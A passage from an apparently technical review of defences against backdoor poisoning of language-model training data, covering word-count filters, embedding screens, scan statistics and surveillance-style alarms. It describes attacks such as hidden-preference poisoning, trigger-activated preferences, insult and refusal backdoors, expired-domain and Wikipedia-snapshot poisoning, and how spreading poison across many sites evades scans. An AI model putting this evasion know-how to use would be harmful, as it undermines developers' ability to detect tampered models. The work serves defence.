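On SST-2, the filter did worse at the lowest poisoning level. With 1% of the data poisoned, or about 673 reviews, it missed 17.1% of them and deleted 18.7% of the clean ones. The roughly 115 poisoned reviews left in gave an attack success rate of 38.2%, against 75.6% without the filter and 16.9% for a clean model. (At 5% and 10% poisoning, the paper prints the same miss and false removal rates for SST-2 as for QNLI, possibly by mistake, so the table above uses only QNLI.)

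The effect of the leftover examples also depends on the model. He and colleagues trained several models on QNLI data cleaned with the stricter filter, which left in about 100 poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 19.1% of the time on BERT-base, a language model from 2018, but 60.3% of the time on RoBERTa-base, a better-trained model of similar design. Both models are tiny by current standards. When a study reports that a filter "defeated" an attack, screeners should check which model the researchers trained afterwards, because a different one might learn the backdoor from the same leftovers.

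A low miss rate is therefore not enough to call a dataset safe. The screener also needs to estimate how many poisoned examples might remain and compare that number with the smallest known to implant a backdoor in a similar model. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smallest number was between 20 and 90.

### A cut-off that needs hundreds of examples

He and colleagues flagged words whose z-scores were at least 18 standard deviations from the mean of all the z-scores in the dataset. If a dataset's z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, the cut-off is a z-score of 36, not 18.

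They chose the cut-off after looking at datasets they had poisoned heavily, where the triggers lay far from everything else. A rare word added to all 13,470 poisoned SST-2 examples would have a z-score of about 100. Triggers in smaller attacks have much lower z-scores. When half the dataset has the target label, a word that occurs only with that label has a z-score equal to the square root of its number of examples. The z-scores of harmless words have a standard deviation of about 1 from chance alone, and real associations make it larger. Even with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect trigger would need 324 examples to reach the cut-off. With a standard deviation of 2, it would need 1,296.

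By this calculation, the filter would miss the phrase "tell me seriously" in Raghuram and colleagues' 181 positive reviews, because its z-score is only 13. An exact test with a Bonferroni correction for 10 million phrases needs just 30 examples to detect a phrase with the same base rate. So word counts can reveal much smaller attacks, but this filter's cut-off is too high to catch them.

The cut-off is less of a problem for rare behaviours. If 2% of examples are refusals, a phrase that occurs in seven examples, all of them refusals, has a z-score of 18.5. An exact test is still the better choice for so few examples.

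### Associations shared by many ordinary words

Gupta and colleagues used a much lower cut-off, removing every word with a z-score above 3 from the training texts and keeping the rest of each text. Flagging a harmless word removes only that word instead of a whole example, so many more false alarms are acceptable. They chose 3 based on how much accuracy they were willing to lose, which was about one percentage point.

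They tested it on a smaller version of SST-2 with 6,920 reviews, of which 5% were poisoned and all were correctly labelled. One attack rewrote reviews in a biblical style, and another used an unusual sentence structure. Their own attack strengthened the association between the positive label and many ordinary words at once. The table shows attack success rates with BERT-base after several defences.

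| Defence | Biblical style | Sentence structure | Many ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% |
| Removing words with z above 3 | 27.9% | 33.9% | 56.7% |
| Removing outliers in the model's internal representations (CUBE) | 31.5% | 49.9% | 66.2% |
| Removing examples with words that strongly influence the model (BKI) | 27.8% | 48.4% | 65.3% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs after training (RAP) | 26.7% | 47.8% | 63.2% |

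Word removal was the best of these defences against two of the three attacks, but it left most of the backdoor in place each time. Some of the attacks' remaining success is probably ordinary error, since a clean model also misclassifies some rewritten reviews. Such errors can't explain why the attack that used many ordinary words still succeeded more than half the time.

In the published word list, "also" appears in 191 positive reviews and 27 negative ones after the poisoning. Its z-score of 10.5 is the highest in the dataset, so the filter easily catches it. But 6,390 words had at least a slight association with the positive label, and many of those associations did not come from the attack. Removing the strongest leaves thousands of weaker ones, and a model can combine many that would each look harmless to a screener. A lower cut-off would remove more of these associations, but it would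 also remove more of the words that make a review positive.

He and colleagues' higher cut-off would probably have missed this attack, since no word in the dataset had a z-score above 10.5. The defence test also used a fairly large amount of poison. In separate experiments with no defence, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time with only 1% of the reviews (69) poisoned.

A year after introducing the z-score filter, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reran it as a baseline in *SEEP* and added an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They describe the filter as protecting only against simple attacks, such as inserted words and sentences.

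### Poisoned text with no telltale words

The screens described so far compare words with labels. Draganov and colleagues tested a filter that needs no labels, because it compares each word's frequency in the suspect dataset with its frequency in a reference corpus. If the ratio for any word in an example exceeds a threshold, the filter deletes that example. They set the threshold so that it would delete no more than 5% of a clean dataset.

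Besides the "BadMagick" set, the word-count filter was tested on two published datasets that change a model's behaviour more indirectly. The test favoured the filter by giving it a clean copy of the same dataset as the reference. It caught every poisoned example in the dataset that gives the model a Hitler persona, but none in the dataset whose signal is a theme, Israeli dishes. A language model told what to look for caught all the poisoned examples in both.

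A theme can be obvious to a reader even when no single word is frequent enough to flag. The screener could group related words by theme and count each group as a unit, as Nobles and colleagues did with topics in emergency-department notes. That would require guessing useful themes beforehand or finding them with a topic model.

The team's own attack is even harder to catch. It trains a model on short, apparently ordinary answers written by another model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom. One answer, to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, is just "59°". The answers contain no explicit references to the preferred subject, but models trained on them still pick up the preference.

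The word-frequency filter removed between 4.1% and 5.4% of these poisoned examples, depending on the subject and the reference corpus. It also removed 3.6% of a clean dataset, so it did little better than deleting examples at random.

Training on the filtered data confirmed the failure. The team asked each model 50 questions like "name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the preferred subject. Across four models and four subjects, the average was 52% when the filter used an ordinary reference corpus and 53% when it used the clean copy. The average was 56% when the team instead deleted 10% of the examples at random, and 0.25% for models trained on clean data.

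This experiment is limited as evidence about backdoors because the models showed the preference all the time, without a trigger, and every training example was poisoned. Removing 5% of such a dataset could hardly have helped, even if the filter had picked the most harmful examples. The team also made a version with a trigger, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan brought out a preference for Catholicism. This backdoor survived both paraphrasing and a language-model judge that had been given details of how the attack worked.

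This attack depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike the attacks Souly and colleagues tested. It was about as effective with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Adding trusted clean data can therefore weaken the attack even if nobody can tell which examples are poisoned, but finding enough trusted data is difficult.

### Screens that use a trained model

Many researchers look for poison in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each text. These screens assume that poisoned examples form a separate group. They usually require training a model on the suspect data first, which takes more computation than counting words.

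He and colleagues compared three other methods with their filter, with 20% of the training data poisoned. A method that looks for the main directions of variation missed more than half the poisoned examples in every test. Clustering missed from 0% to 100%, depending on the dataset and attack. DAN, which also needs a clean sample for comparison, missed at most 2.4% in 11 of the 12 tests, but it missed 80.9% of the rewritten sentences in SST-2.

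DAN did better than word counts on the rewritten news articles. It missed 1.1% of them, and the attack success rate fell to 5.8%, compared with 99.5% with the stricter word filter. But DAN did badly when less of the data was poisoned. At 1% poisoning on QNLI, it missed 71.8% of the rewritten texts and clustering missed 99.3%, while single-word scores missed 0.4%. With few poisoned examples, there may be no visible group for DAN and clustering to find.

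CUBE also made no difference to any of the three attacks tested by Gupta and colleagues, who suspect that poisoned examples stand out in the representations only if their labels are wrong. The hidden-preference attack defeated four screens based on text representations. After those screens, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the preferred subject in 30% to 82% of answers. Even the judge that was given the attack and its subject flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. So the failure of word counts on this dataset is no reason to prefer one of these other screens.

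Newer methods use information about how a model learns each example. *SEEP* starts with the 1% of examples that the model labels most confidently during training, then adds their nearest neighbours in the model's representations. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues track each example's loss, a measure of the model's error, during training. They convert this record into frequencies, as in sound analysis, and look for outliers. Across images, audio and text, they report detecting, without any clean reference data, at least 95.52% of poisoned examples while wrongly flagging at most 0.61% of clean ones.

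Even that could leave up to 45 of 1,000 poisoned examples in the dataset, which might be enough for some backdoors. Nobody appears to have tested whether word counts would catch the remaining examples. Combining the two approaches seems worth trying because they use different information and word counts add little computation.

### Small attacks, web text and missing labels

The smallest attack in the z-score experiments used about 346 poisoned examples. Real attacks may need far fewer. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers (2025)* reports that 20 poisoned examples among 454,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that describes computer code. In principle, an exact test could still find a phrase that occurs in 20 examples if the target behaviour is rare. But harmless phrases would also be associated with that behaviour, and no one seems to have measured how high the trigger phrase would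 rank among them.

Pretraining text is even further from the tested conditions. The 250 poisoned documents from the earlier example make up about 0.0001% of a corpus of 260 million, a share around 10,000 times lower than the lowest tested by He and colleagues. A filter set to wrongly remove 5% of clean documents would also discard 13 million of them. A developer could perhaps do without those documents, but nobody could read them all to look for the trigger.

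The closest evidence at this scale concerns ordinary quality filters, which developers use to remove spam and badly written pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild (2026)* compares how often these filters keep published poisoned texts and their clean counterparts. The rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and some filters kept the SUDO documents slightly more often than the clean versions. In one test, a rare-word trigger in reviews lowered the share kept by 3.4 points, entirely because of a filter for unpredictable text that published pipelines leave out. These filters don't compare phrase counts with expected counts, so their failure is little evidence about whether a word-count screen would work. However, the results do mean that developers can't rely on their existing filters to remove the poison first.

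Most data for text generators has no labels either. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, note that the word-removal method of Gupta and colleagues works only for classification because it needs a label for each example. Kim and Lee tested attacks that made models insult the user or refuse harmless requests. A classifier could flag both behaviors, and those flags could serve as labels. Nobody appears to have published work that scores phrases in poisoned text against such flags.

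Kim and Lee tested a related defence called ONION, which deletes unexpected words from a user's request before the request reaches the model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to give insulting answers, it cut the success rate of a nonsense-word trigger from 83.5% to 29.4%. The rate fell less when the trigger was an inserted sentence (from 96.3% to 80.6%) or an unusual sentence structure (from 96.3% to 86.6%). ONION checks each request separately, so it can't detect that the same ordinary sentence keeps appearing with the same behaviour. A count across the training data could detect this, but the result would depend on how accurately the classifier marks insults and refusals.

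## Searching for clusters across phrases, sources and dates

The screens described so far score one word or phrase at a time across the whole dataset. A scan statistic scores groups instead, such as all the documents from one website in one month. The text examples in this section are invented, and the measured results come from health records, images and audio.

A group can be statistically significant even if none of its members is. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 documents in a corpus as gibberish, and one person has bought 20 small websites that the corpus includes. Based on its size, each site should have 0.4 marked documents, but each has two. The probability of two or more is about 6%, so no single site looks suspicious. The 20 sites add only 32 extra documents, too few to notice in a corpus total that typically varies by about 100. But together the sites have 40 marked documents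 where 8 were expected, and the Poisson probability of 40 or more is about 7 × 10^−16.

In *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, Neill (2012) makes the same point about hospitals. A 20% rise in fever cases at three hospitals can be too small to notice at any one of them or in the city's total.

### Scoring one group

The statistician Martin Kulldorff published the standard version of the scan statistic in 1997. It scores a group with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the counts if the group has its own rate, divided by their probability if the group and everything else share one rate.

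Let C be the number of marked documents in the group and B the expected number, with C_all and B_all as the totals for the corpus. Suppose the true rate is q times the expected rate inside the group and r times the expected rate outside it. Under the Poisson model, the probability of the counts is proportional to:

e^(−qB) · q^C · e^(−r(B_all − B)) · r^(C_all − C)

If q and r can differ, the values that make the observed counts most likely are q = C / B and r = (C_all − C) / (B_all − B). If they have to be equal, the best value for both is C_all / B_all. In both cases the exponential terms multiply to e^(−C_all), so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other. The logarithm of what remains is the score:

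F = C ln(C / B) + (C_all − C) ln[(C_all − C) / (B_all − B)] − C_all ln(C_all / B_all)

A group gets a score of 0 if its rate is no higher than the rate elsewhere. For the 20 websites, both totals are 10,000, so the last term is zero:

F = 40 ln(40 / 8) + 9,960 ln(9,960 / 9,992) = 64.38 − 31.95 = 32.43

The counts are therefore about 10^14 times more likely if the 20 sites have their own rate.

A common variant compares the group only with its own expected count, F = C ln(C / B) + B − C. It also gives 32.4 here, but the two scores differ when a behaviour becomes more common everywhere. If every source has 20% more gibberish than its past record predicts, Kulldorff's score is 0 for every group, while the variant gives the whole corpus a score of 188. According to Neill, the variant detects both small and large affected areas well, while Kulldorff's version detects only small ones well. A screener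 may still prefer Kulldorff's version if the classifier has changed since the expected counts were made, because a change that affects all sources equally doesn't raise any group's Kulldorff score.

### How high a score has to be

The usual test compares the highest score in the real data with the highest score in each of many random datasets, much like the shuffling of marks described earlier. Each random dataset is made by assigning the 10,000 marked documents to sources at random, with probability proportional to each source's expected count. Park and colleagues generated 9,999 random datasets for their tree-based scan.

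A threshold for the score can also be calculated quickly without simulation. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that a group chosen in advance reaches a score of F by chance is at most e^(−F). For a search over m groups, a threshold of ln(m / α) therefore keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most α. With a million groups and a 1% chance, the threshold is 18.4, which the 20 websites easily exceed. This threshold is somewhat stricter than necessary, especially when groups overlap.

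Both methods assume Poisson variation, but real websites vary much more than that. A screener who has earlier deliveries they trust can run the same scan on each one and see how high the top score usually gets. If ordinary deliveries regularly produce a top score of 60, a score of 32 is no reason for alarm, even if it is rare in the simulation.

### Choosing the groups

Nobles and colleagues grouped emergency visits by several properties at once, such as one topic at one hospital over one to three hours. Training data can be grouped in a similar way, by phrase, source and date.

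| Property | Possible groups | What might cause a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One website, or all sites with the same owner or host | An attacker buys several domains |
| Contributor | One worker or account, or accounts opened in the same week | A contractor submits poisoned examples |
| Date | One to three consecutive months or deliveries | A script posts comments for a few weeks |
| Topic | Recipes, film reviews, software help | An attacker writes all the poison on one subject |
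| Behaviour | Gibberish, refusals, switches of language | The target behaviour is one of these |

Combining 50 topics, five behaviours, 10,000 websites plus the option of all websites together, and every run of one to three months in two years produces about 173 million groups. The quick rule then requires a score of 23.6 instead of 18.4, so adding a property reduces sensitivity only slightly, though it does add computation. The screener has to choose the groups before seeing where the marked documents are, or the test won't account for the choice.

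Counting marked documents by group doesn't require a list of phrases. If a group has unusually many, the screener can look for a trigger by scoring the phrases inside it against those elsewhere. The scan also catches a website that contains only poisoned documents, which comparisons within each source miss. If 1% of the corpus is gibberish, the expected number of marked documents among the site's 250 is 2.5. All 250 are marked, so the site scores about 900.

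But unpoisoned sources with an unusual style also stand out. A scan that used the same expected rate of gibberish for every source would rank the programming forum from the earlier example first, because of its error logs. It is better to base each source's expected count on its own past. Nobles and colleagues did this with the previous 28 days of visits, averaging the usual count for the hour of the day being checked with the usual count for other hours. A website new to the corpus has no past counts, so the screener would have to use the rate for similar sites, and new sites will cause more false alarms.

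### Scanning a hierarchy of phrases

An attacker may use several spellings or synonyms as triggers, so that no single phrase occurs often. The screener could add up the counts for related phrases, but would have to decide how broad to make each group. A tree-based scan tests groups at every level of breadth. Individual phrases are the leaves of the tree, and related leaves join into larger and larger branches. The scan uses Kulldorff's score to compare everything on each branch with the rest of the tree.

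Here is a small tree for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, 1,000 of which are refusals. The leaves are spellings, the level above them is words, and the top level is a meaning.

| Branch | Examples | Refusals expected | Refusals found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaking frankly (meaning)** | 500 | 10 | 38 | 23.1 |
| **honestly (word)** | 250 | 5 | 16 | 7.7 |
| "honestly" | 200 | 4 | 11 | 4.2 |
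| "honestley" | 50 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| **frankly (word)** | 150 | 3 | 12 | 7.7 |
| "frankly" | 100 | 2 | 7 | 3.8 |
| "frankley" | 50 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| **candidly (word)** | 100 | 2 | 10 | 8.1 |
| "candidly" | 50 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| "candidley" | 50 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |

Cutting at the top of this branch separates 500 examples, 7.6% of them refusals, from 49,500 others, of which 1.9% are refusals. The score is:

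38 ln(38 / 10) + 962 ln(962 / 990) = 50.7 − 27.6 = 23.1

If the whole tree has 10 million branches and leaves, the quick rule requires a score of 20.7 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%. Only the meaning reaches that score. Every spelling and word scores far below it, so a screen of single phrases would have missed them all.

An example that contains both "frankly" and "honestly" should count only once for the branch. Brown and colleagues avoided double counting in health-plan records by using only each patient's first new diagnosis. For text, it is simpler to count distinct examples on each branch and shuffle the refusal marks among whole examples.

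Drug-safety researchers have ready-made trees. For example, the World Health Organization's list of adverse reactions puts "blood pH decreased" under acidosis, and acidosis under metabolic and nutritional disorders. A screener would have to build a tree for phrases, either from a spelling corrector and a thesaurus or by grouping words that occur in similar contexts, and must do so without using the refusal counts. A poor tree can hide an attack, because the scan finds only groups that form a branch. If the thesaurus put "candidly" under photography, the correct branch would lose 10 of its 38 refusals and its score would fall to 15, which is too low.

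*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies that develop or apply the tree-based scan. The scan was introduced in 2003 to study deaths from occupational disease, and its most common use is now vaccine safety. Every database in the review holds health data. Eleven of the 16 vaccine studies used a version that searches branches and time periods together, which would suit a trigger that a contractor used for only a few weeks. The review also reports that the Poisson version can raise too many false alarms in small samples when the comparison count is zero, a problem that rare phrases would often cause.

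### Searching every combination of sources

A tree contains only the groups that someone thought to include. To catch an attacker who posts on seven unrelated websites, the screener would ideally check every possible combination of sites. But N sites form 2^N combinations, so even a short list of sites produces too many to check one by one. Neill calculated that scoring every combination of 97 postal districts in Pennsylvania would take more than 10^20 years for a single day of data.

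His method, called fast subset scanning, finds the best combination without checking them all. It ranks the sites by their ratio of observed to expected counts, c / b, then scores the top site, the top two, the top three and so on. One of these N groups always has the highest score of all 2^N. Neill calls this the linear-time subset scanning property. In symbols, where R₁ is the site with the highest ratio, R₂ the next, and so on:

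max F(S) over all groups S = max F({R₁, …, Rⱼ}) over j = 1, …, N

For instance, take five websites with the simpler score C ln(C / B) + B − C.

| Site added | Found / expected at that site | Total found | Total expected | Score of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 1.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| B | 12 / 3 | 21 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| C | 10 / 4 | 31 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| D | 30 / 28 | 61 | 36.5 | 6.8 |
| E | 5 / 6 | 66 | 42.5 | 5.5 |

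The best group is A, B and C. The other 26 possible groups can't beat it, so there is no need to score them.

The property holds for any score that meets three conditions. The score must depend only on the group's total count and total expected count, with every expected count above zero. It must increase with the total count when the total expected count is fixed. It must also be quasi-convex, which means that anywhere on a straight line between two pairs of totals, the score is no higher than the larger of the scores at the two ends.

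To see why this is enough, suppose the best group included a site with a ratio of 2 but left out one with a ratio of 3. Neill shows that at least one of two changes, dropping the weaker site or adding the stronger one, will not lower the score. Repeating such changes eventually leads to a group with no gaps in the ranking.

Kulldorff's score and the simpler variant both meet the conditions. The negative binomial model, which allows for bursty words, also needs the assumption that the variance is the same multiple of the mean at every site. With the ranking, the search over 97 districts took about 0.04 seconds per day of data.

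A fast search over all combinations still has a statistical problem, because it can collect every site that happens to be slightly above average. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 websites, each with an expected count of 1, and no poison. About 2,600 sites will have two or more marked documents by chance, and together they will score about 1,800. The 20 websites from the start of this section, which score 32.4, would be impossible to notice.

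For a related reason, Neill recommends searching only among neighbouring districts. The best unrestricted group may consist of districts at opposite ends of the county. His restricted scan takes each district in turn with its nearest neighbours and finds the best combination within that set. He reports that such scans detected outbreaks two days sooner than existing methods.

Websites could count as neighbours if they share a host, link to one another or changed owners in the same month. With 10,000 neighbourhoods of 20 sites each, there are about 10 billion possible groups, so the quick rule requires a score of 27.7. The 20 websites would pass again if one neighbourhood contained them all.

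### Scanning p-values instead of counts

Some suspicious properties aren't counts. For example, a document may be unusually unpredictable, have an odd length or contain too many links. A nonparametric scan converts each property into a p-value by comparing it with the same property in trusted documents, then looks for a group with too many small p-values. The scan doesn't need a Poisson model or any other formula for how the properties vary.

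One common score, named after Berk and Jones, compares the share s of p-values below a threshold α with the share expected by chance, which is α itself:

F = N · [s ln(s / α) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s) / (1 − α))]

N is the number of p-values in the group. If 20 out of 100 are below 0.05 when chance predicts 5, the score is 14. This is Kulldorff's formula with small p-values in place of marked documents. The scan tries many values of α and keeps the highest score.

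McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, proved that such scores also allow a fast search, and used it to find groups of records that are unusual in the same few attributes. With documents as the records, the search would return both the suspicious documents and the properties that make them unusual, so a reviewer would know what to check first.

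Researchers have applied this scan to neural networks' activations, the values a network computes internally for each input. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, looked for computer-generated images mixed in with real photographs. They recorded each activation for 5,000 real images, then calculated how extreme each test image's activations were by comparison. The scan then alternated between finding the most unusual images for a fixed set of activations and the most unusual activations for a fixed set of images, until the score stopped rising.

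The method was very good at detecting whether a batch contained generated images. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.999 for fully generated faces and 1.0 for edited ones. Picking out the generated images was harder when the batch contained few of them. In one layer of the network, 94% of the flagged images were generated when half the batch was, but only 48% were when a tenth of it was. When generated images are that rare, Cintas and colleagues recommend scoring images one at a time instead. Poisoned documents are usually far rarer than one in ten, so a scan of a whole dataset would probably flag mostly clean documents.

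The scan's accuracy also depends heavily on which layer it examines. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) used the scan to find recordings altered slightly to fool speech-recognition software. On one system, the AUC was 0.98 in the best layer and 0.04 in the worst, where clean recordings nearly always scored higher than altered ones. On another system, the best layer reached only 0.755. Without known examples of the attack, a screener can't be sure which layer to use.

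Both experiments looked for inputs that might deceive a finished model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) does address poisoned training data, and reports that poisoned and clean film reviews form separate groups in the last hidden layer of a model trained on them. It doesn't use a scan statistic. He and colleagues found that a clustering method missed nearly all the poisoned examples when they made up only 1% of the data. A scan might do better with a small group, but nobody appears to have tried it.

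### The closest test on free text

The New York system of Nobles and colleagues is the best evidence that a scan can find useful clusters in messy text. It uses a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same notes. The system learns 25 topics from past visits and keeps them fixed, then learns 25 more from the last three hours that are as different as possible from the old ones. It assigns each patient's note to the topic that fits best, and the scan looks for groups with unusually many notes on one of the new topics.

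The team compared this system with a keyword scan that used the same score but counted single words. In the blinded review, 320 of the topic scan's top 500 clusters were meaningful, compared with 246 of the keyword scan's. To find 100 meaningful clusters, an official would have had to read 159 from the topic scan or 225 from the keyword scan.

Of the topic scan's 200 highest-scoring clusters, however, officials rated 26 highly relevant to public health and 102 meaningful but not relevant, including 28 about motor accidents. The team therefore let officials mark topics to monitor or ignore. The system adds both kinds to its fixed topics but doesn't scan the ignored ones.

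A second blinded test covered about 3.5 million visits over nine months. Officials judged each day's five highest-scoring clusters from two versions of the system, one of which learned from their judgments every two weeks. That version found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for the other. It showed officials three clusters similar to ones they had already dismissed, compared with 78 for the version without feedback.

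Feedback could be just as useful for screening text, where most alarms are harmless and many will recur with every delivery. But if a reviewer tells the system to ignore error logs, an attacker can hide poisoned documents by disguising them as error logs. Ignoring a topic only at its usual rate and in its usual sources would be safer, because a sudden increase would still raise an alarm.

The system also found clusters of ordinary words. When the team ran it on records from the first COVID-19 wave in 2020, 29 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters were very probably due to the disease, but only 10 of those used the words "covid", "19" or "coronavirus". Most of the others were common complaints such as cough and fever. This is encouraging for finding triggers made of common words, although these clusters were large for their time and place, the biggest having 164 patients at one hospital in 12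 hours.

Neither blinded test shows how many real events the system missed, because nobody had a complete list of them. Nobles and colleagues warn that the system can miss an event that hospitals describe in different words, because the cases then end up in separate topics. An attacker could cause the same problem deliberately. Training documents are also much longer than a nurse's note and often cover several subjects, so giving each document a single topic would work less well. A screener could divide the documents into paragraphs first.

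### Does poison form clusters?

A scan over sources and dates helps only if the poison is concentrated in some of them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on this. It studied two ways to get poisoned material into public datasets, and both would leave clusters.

The first uses expired web addresses. Many image datasets are lists of links with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a simulated attack on the same dataset, replacing 1,000 images made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

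An attacker on a budget would buy the domains that offer the most images per dollar, so the poison would be concentrated on a few sites. Unusually, these sites would also all have changed owners after the dataset's makers compiled the list of image links. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains with new owners and altered images. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain among those with more than 10 images, and its owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. The search dates from 2022 and covered only images, so it provides little evidence about text collected since then.

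The other method uses the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, the complete copies that many developers train on. Wikipedia copies its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when a given article will be copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently.

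Grouping edits by calendar date would hide this pattern, because copying all the articles takes nearly a day and each is copied at a different time. The screener should instead group edits by how many minutes before the copy they were made and by whether a volunteer later undid them. Ordinary vandalism in a snapshot will also tend to be very recent, since volunteers have already removed the older cases, so the expected count should come from earlier snapshots. Carlini and colleagues suggest preventing the attack by copying articles in random order, or by waiting long enough for volunteers to undo bad edits.

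Other attacks would leave no cluster by source. The comment-planting attack that Graf and colleagues simulated could put each of 250 poisoned documents on a different website. The next table shows how quickly the evidence disappears as the poison is spread over more websites. It assumes that every website has 1,000 clean documents and that the classifier marks 1% of them, along with every poisoned document, as gibberish. With a million websites in the corpus, a score of 18.4 is enough to raise an alarm.

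| Websites with poison | Poisoned documents on each | Marked documents expected / found on each | Score of each website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 10 / 260 | 597 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 / 60 | 57.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 / 35 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 / 15 | 1.1 |
| 250 | 1 | 10 / 11 | 0.05 |

An attacker who used more than about ten websites would avoid a scan of single sites. The scan could still work if the sites have something else in common. If the screener knows that 50 of them belong to one owner, that group has 750 marked documents instead of the expected 500, which gives it a score of 54. A script that posts all its comments in one week might leave a cluster in time, but only if the dataset records when each comment was posted.

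Poisoned documents share a trigger phrase even when they are scattered across sources, so the phrase's count across the whole corpus is the same wherever the attacker put them. A scan over sources should therefore supplement phrase counts, not replace them.

We can't tell from the published experiments how often a scan would succeed. Souly and colleagues, for example, mixed their poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, so there is no cluster to find. A fair test would need poisoned text with realistic websites, authors and dates, and the result would depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about the attacker's budget and habits.

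## Watching incoming data for sudden jumps

Much training data arrives in batches. Web crawls come in monthly, contractors deliver weekly, and user feedback and fine-tuning uploads can arrive every day. An outbreak alarm checks each batch as it comes in, so a developer can hold back a suspicious one before training a model on it.

The screener can track how often a phrase appears, or how often it appears together with a marked behaviour. Most of the invented examples below use a phrase that normally appears in four new documents a day.

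### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects rises that are too small to stand out on any one day. Each day the screener adds the new count to a running sum, then subtracts the expected count and a small allowance. If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is today's count, μ is the expected count and k is the allowance. The allowance keeps the sum close to zero in normal times, and a common choice is half the rise that the screener most wants to catch. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a chosen level. With an expected count of 4, an allowance of 1 and an alarm level of 8, three busy days look like this:

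| Day | Count | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 + 7 − 4 − 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 + 8 − 4 − 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 + 9 − 4 − 1 | 9 (alarm) |

Under the Poisson model, the chance of a count at least this high is 11% on the first day, 5% on the second and 2% on the third. None of these counts would stand out in a daily check. But the three days together have 24 documents where 12 were expected, and the chance of a total at least that high is about 0.15%.

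A prospective scan also combines several days, but it doesn't require an allowance. Every day, the screener applies the scan formula to the last day, the last two days, the last three and so on, and keeps the highest score. On day three of the example, the simpler version of the formula gives 2.3 for one day, 3.8 for two and 4.6 for three. If the day before the rise had a count of 4, the four-day score is 3.7, so the three-day window scores highest and correctly identifies the day the rise began. The threshold has to account for all the windows and the daily repetition of the search.

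In *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024) used random simulations to correct for testing many time windows and symptom groups at once. They worked with completed trials, so their results don't show how quickly a daily scan would raise an alarm.

### Alarms that need only a week of history

Before 2001, most outbreak alarms needed at least five years of past data. After someone sent anthrax through the US mail that autumn, health departments wanted alarms that they could set up quickly, as Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) recount in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*. The Early Aberration Reporting System, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, offers three:

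- C1 compares today's count with the previous seven days. It raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations above their mean.
- C2 does the same but skips the two most recent days, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the baseline.
- C3 combines the C2 scores of the last three days. It adds up the amounts by which they exceed 1, and raises an alarm if the total is above 2.

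Suppose the daily counts are 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 4 and 4, followed by the same 7, 8 and 9. C2's threshold is 7.9 on each of the last three days, so it raises an alarm at the 8. C1 starts with the same threshold, but the rising counts enter its baseline and push its threshold to 9.4 and then 11.2, so it never raises an alarm.

These methods need only about a week of data, so they suit a new contractor or a phrase that has only just appeared. They work badly for rare phrases, because if a phrase hasn't occurred for a week, its standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) point out in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* that a minimum standard deviation of 0.2 is too low, because a single case then scores 5.

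One study tested four changes to C2 by adding artificial cases to real clinic records: a minimum standard deviation of 1, a 28-day baseline, separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, and an adjustment for the total number of visits. With the alarm rate fixed at 1% of days, the changes raised the share of artificial increases detected from 41% to 82% in military clinics. In hospital emergency departments, the changes other than separate weekday and weekend baselines raised it from 40% to 65%.

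Phrase counts need an adjustment like the one for total visits, because batches of text differ in size. But an alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a large phrase list, since 100,000 phrases would produce 1,000 alarms a day.

### Using years of past counts

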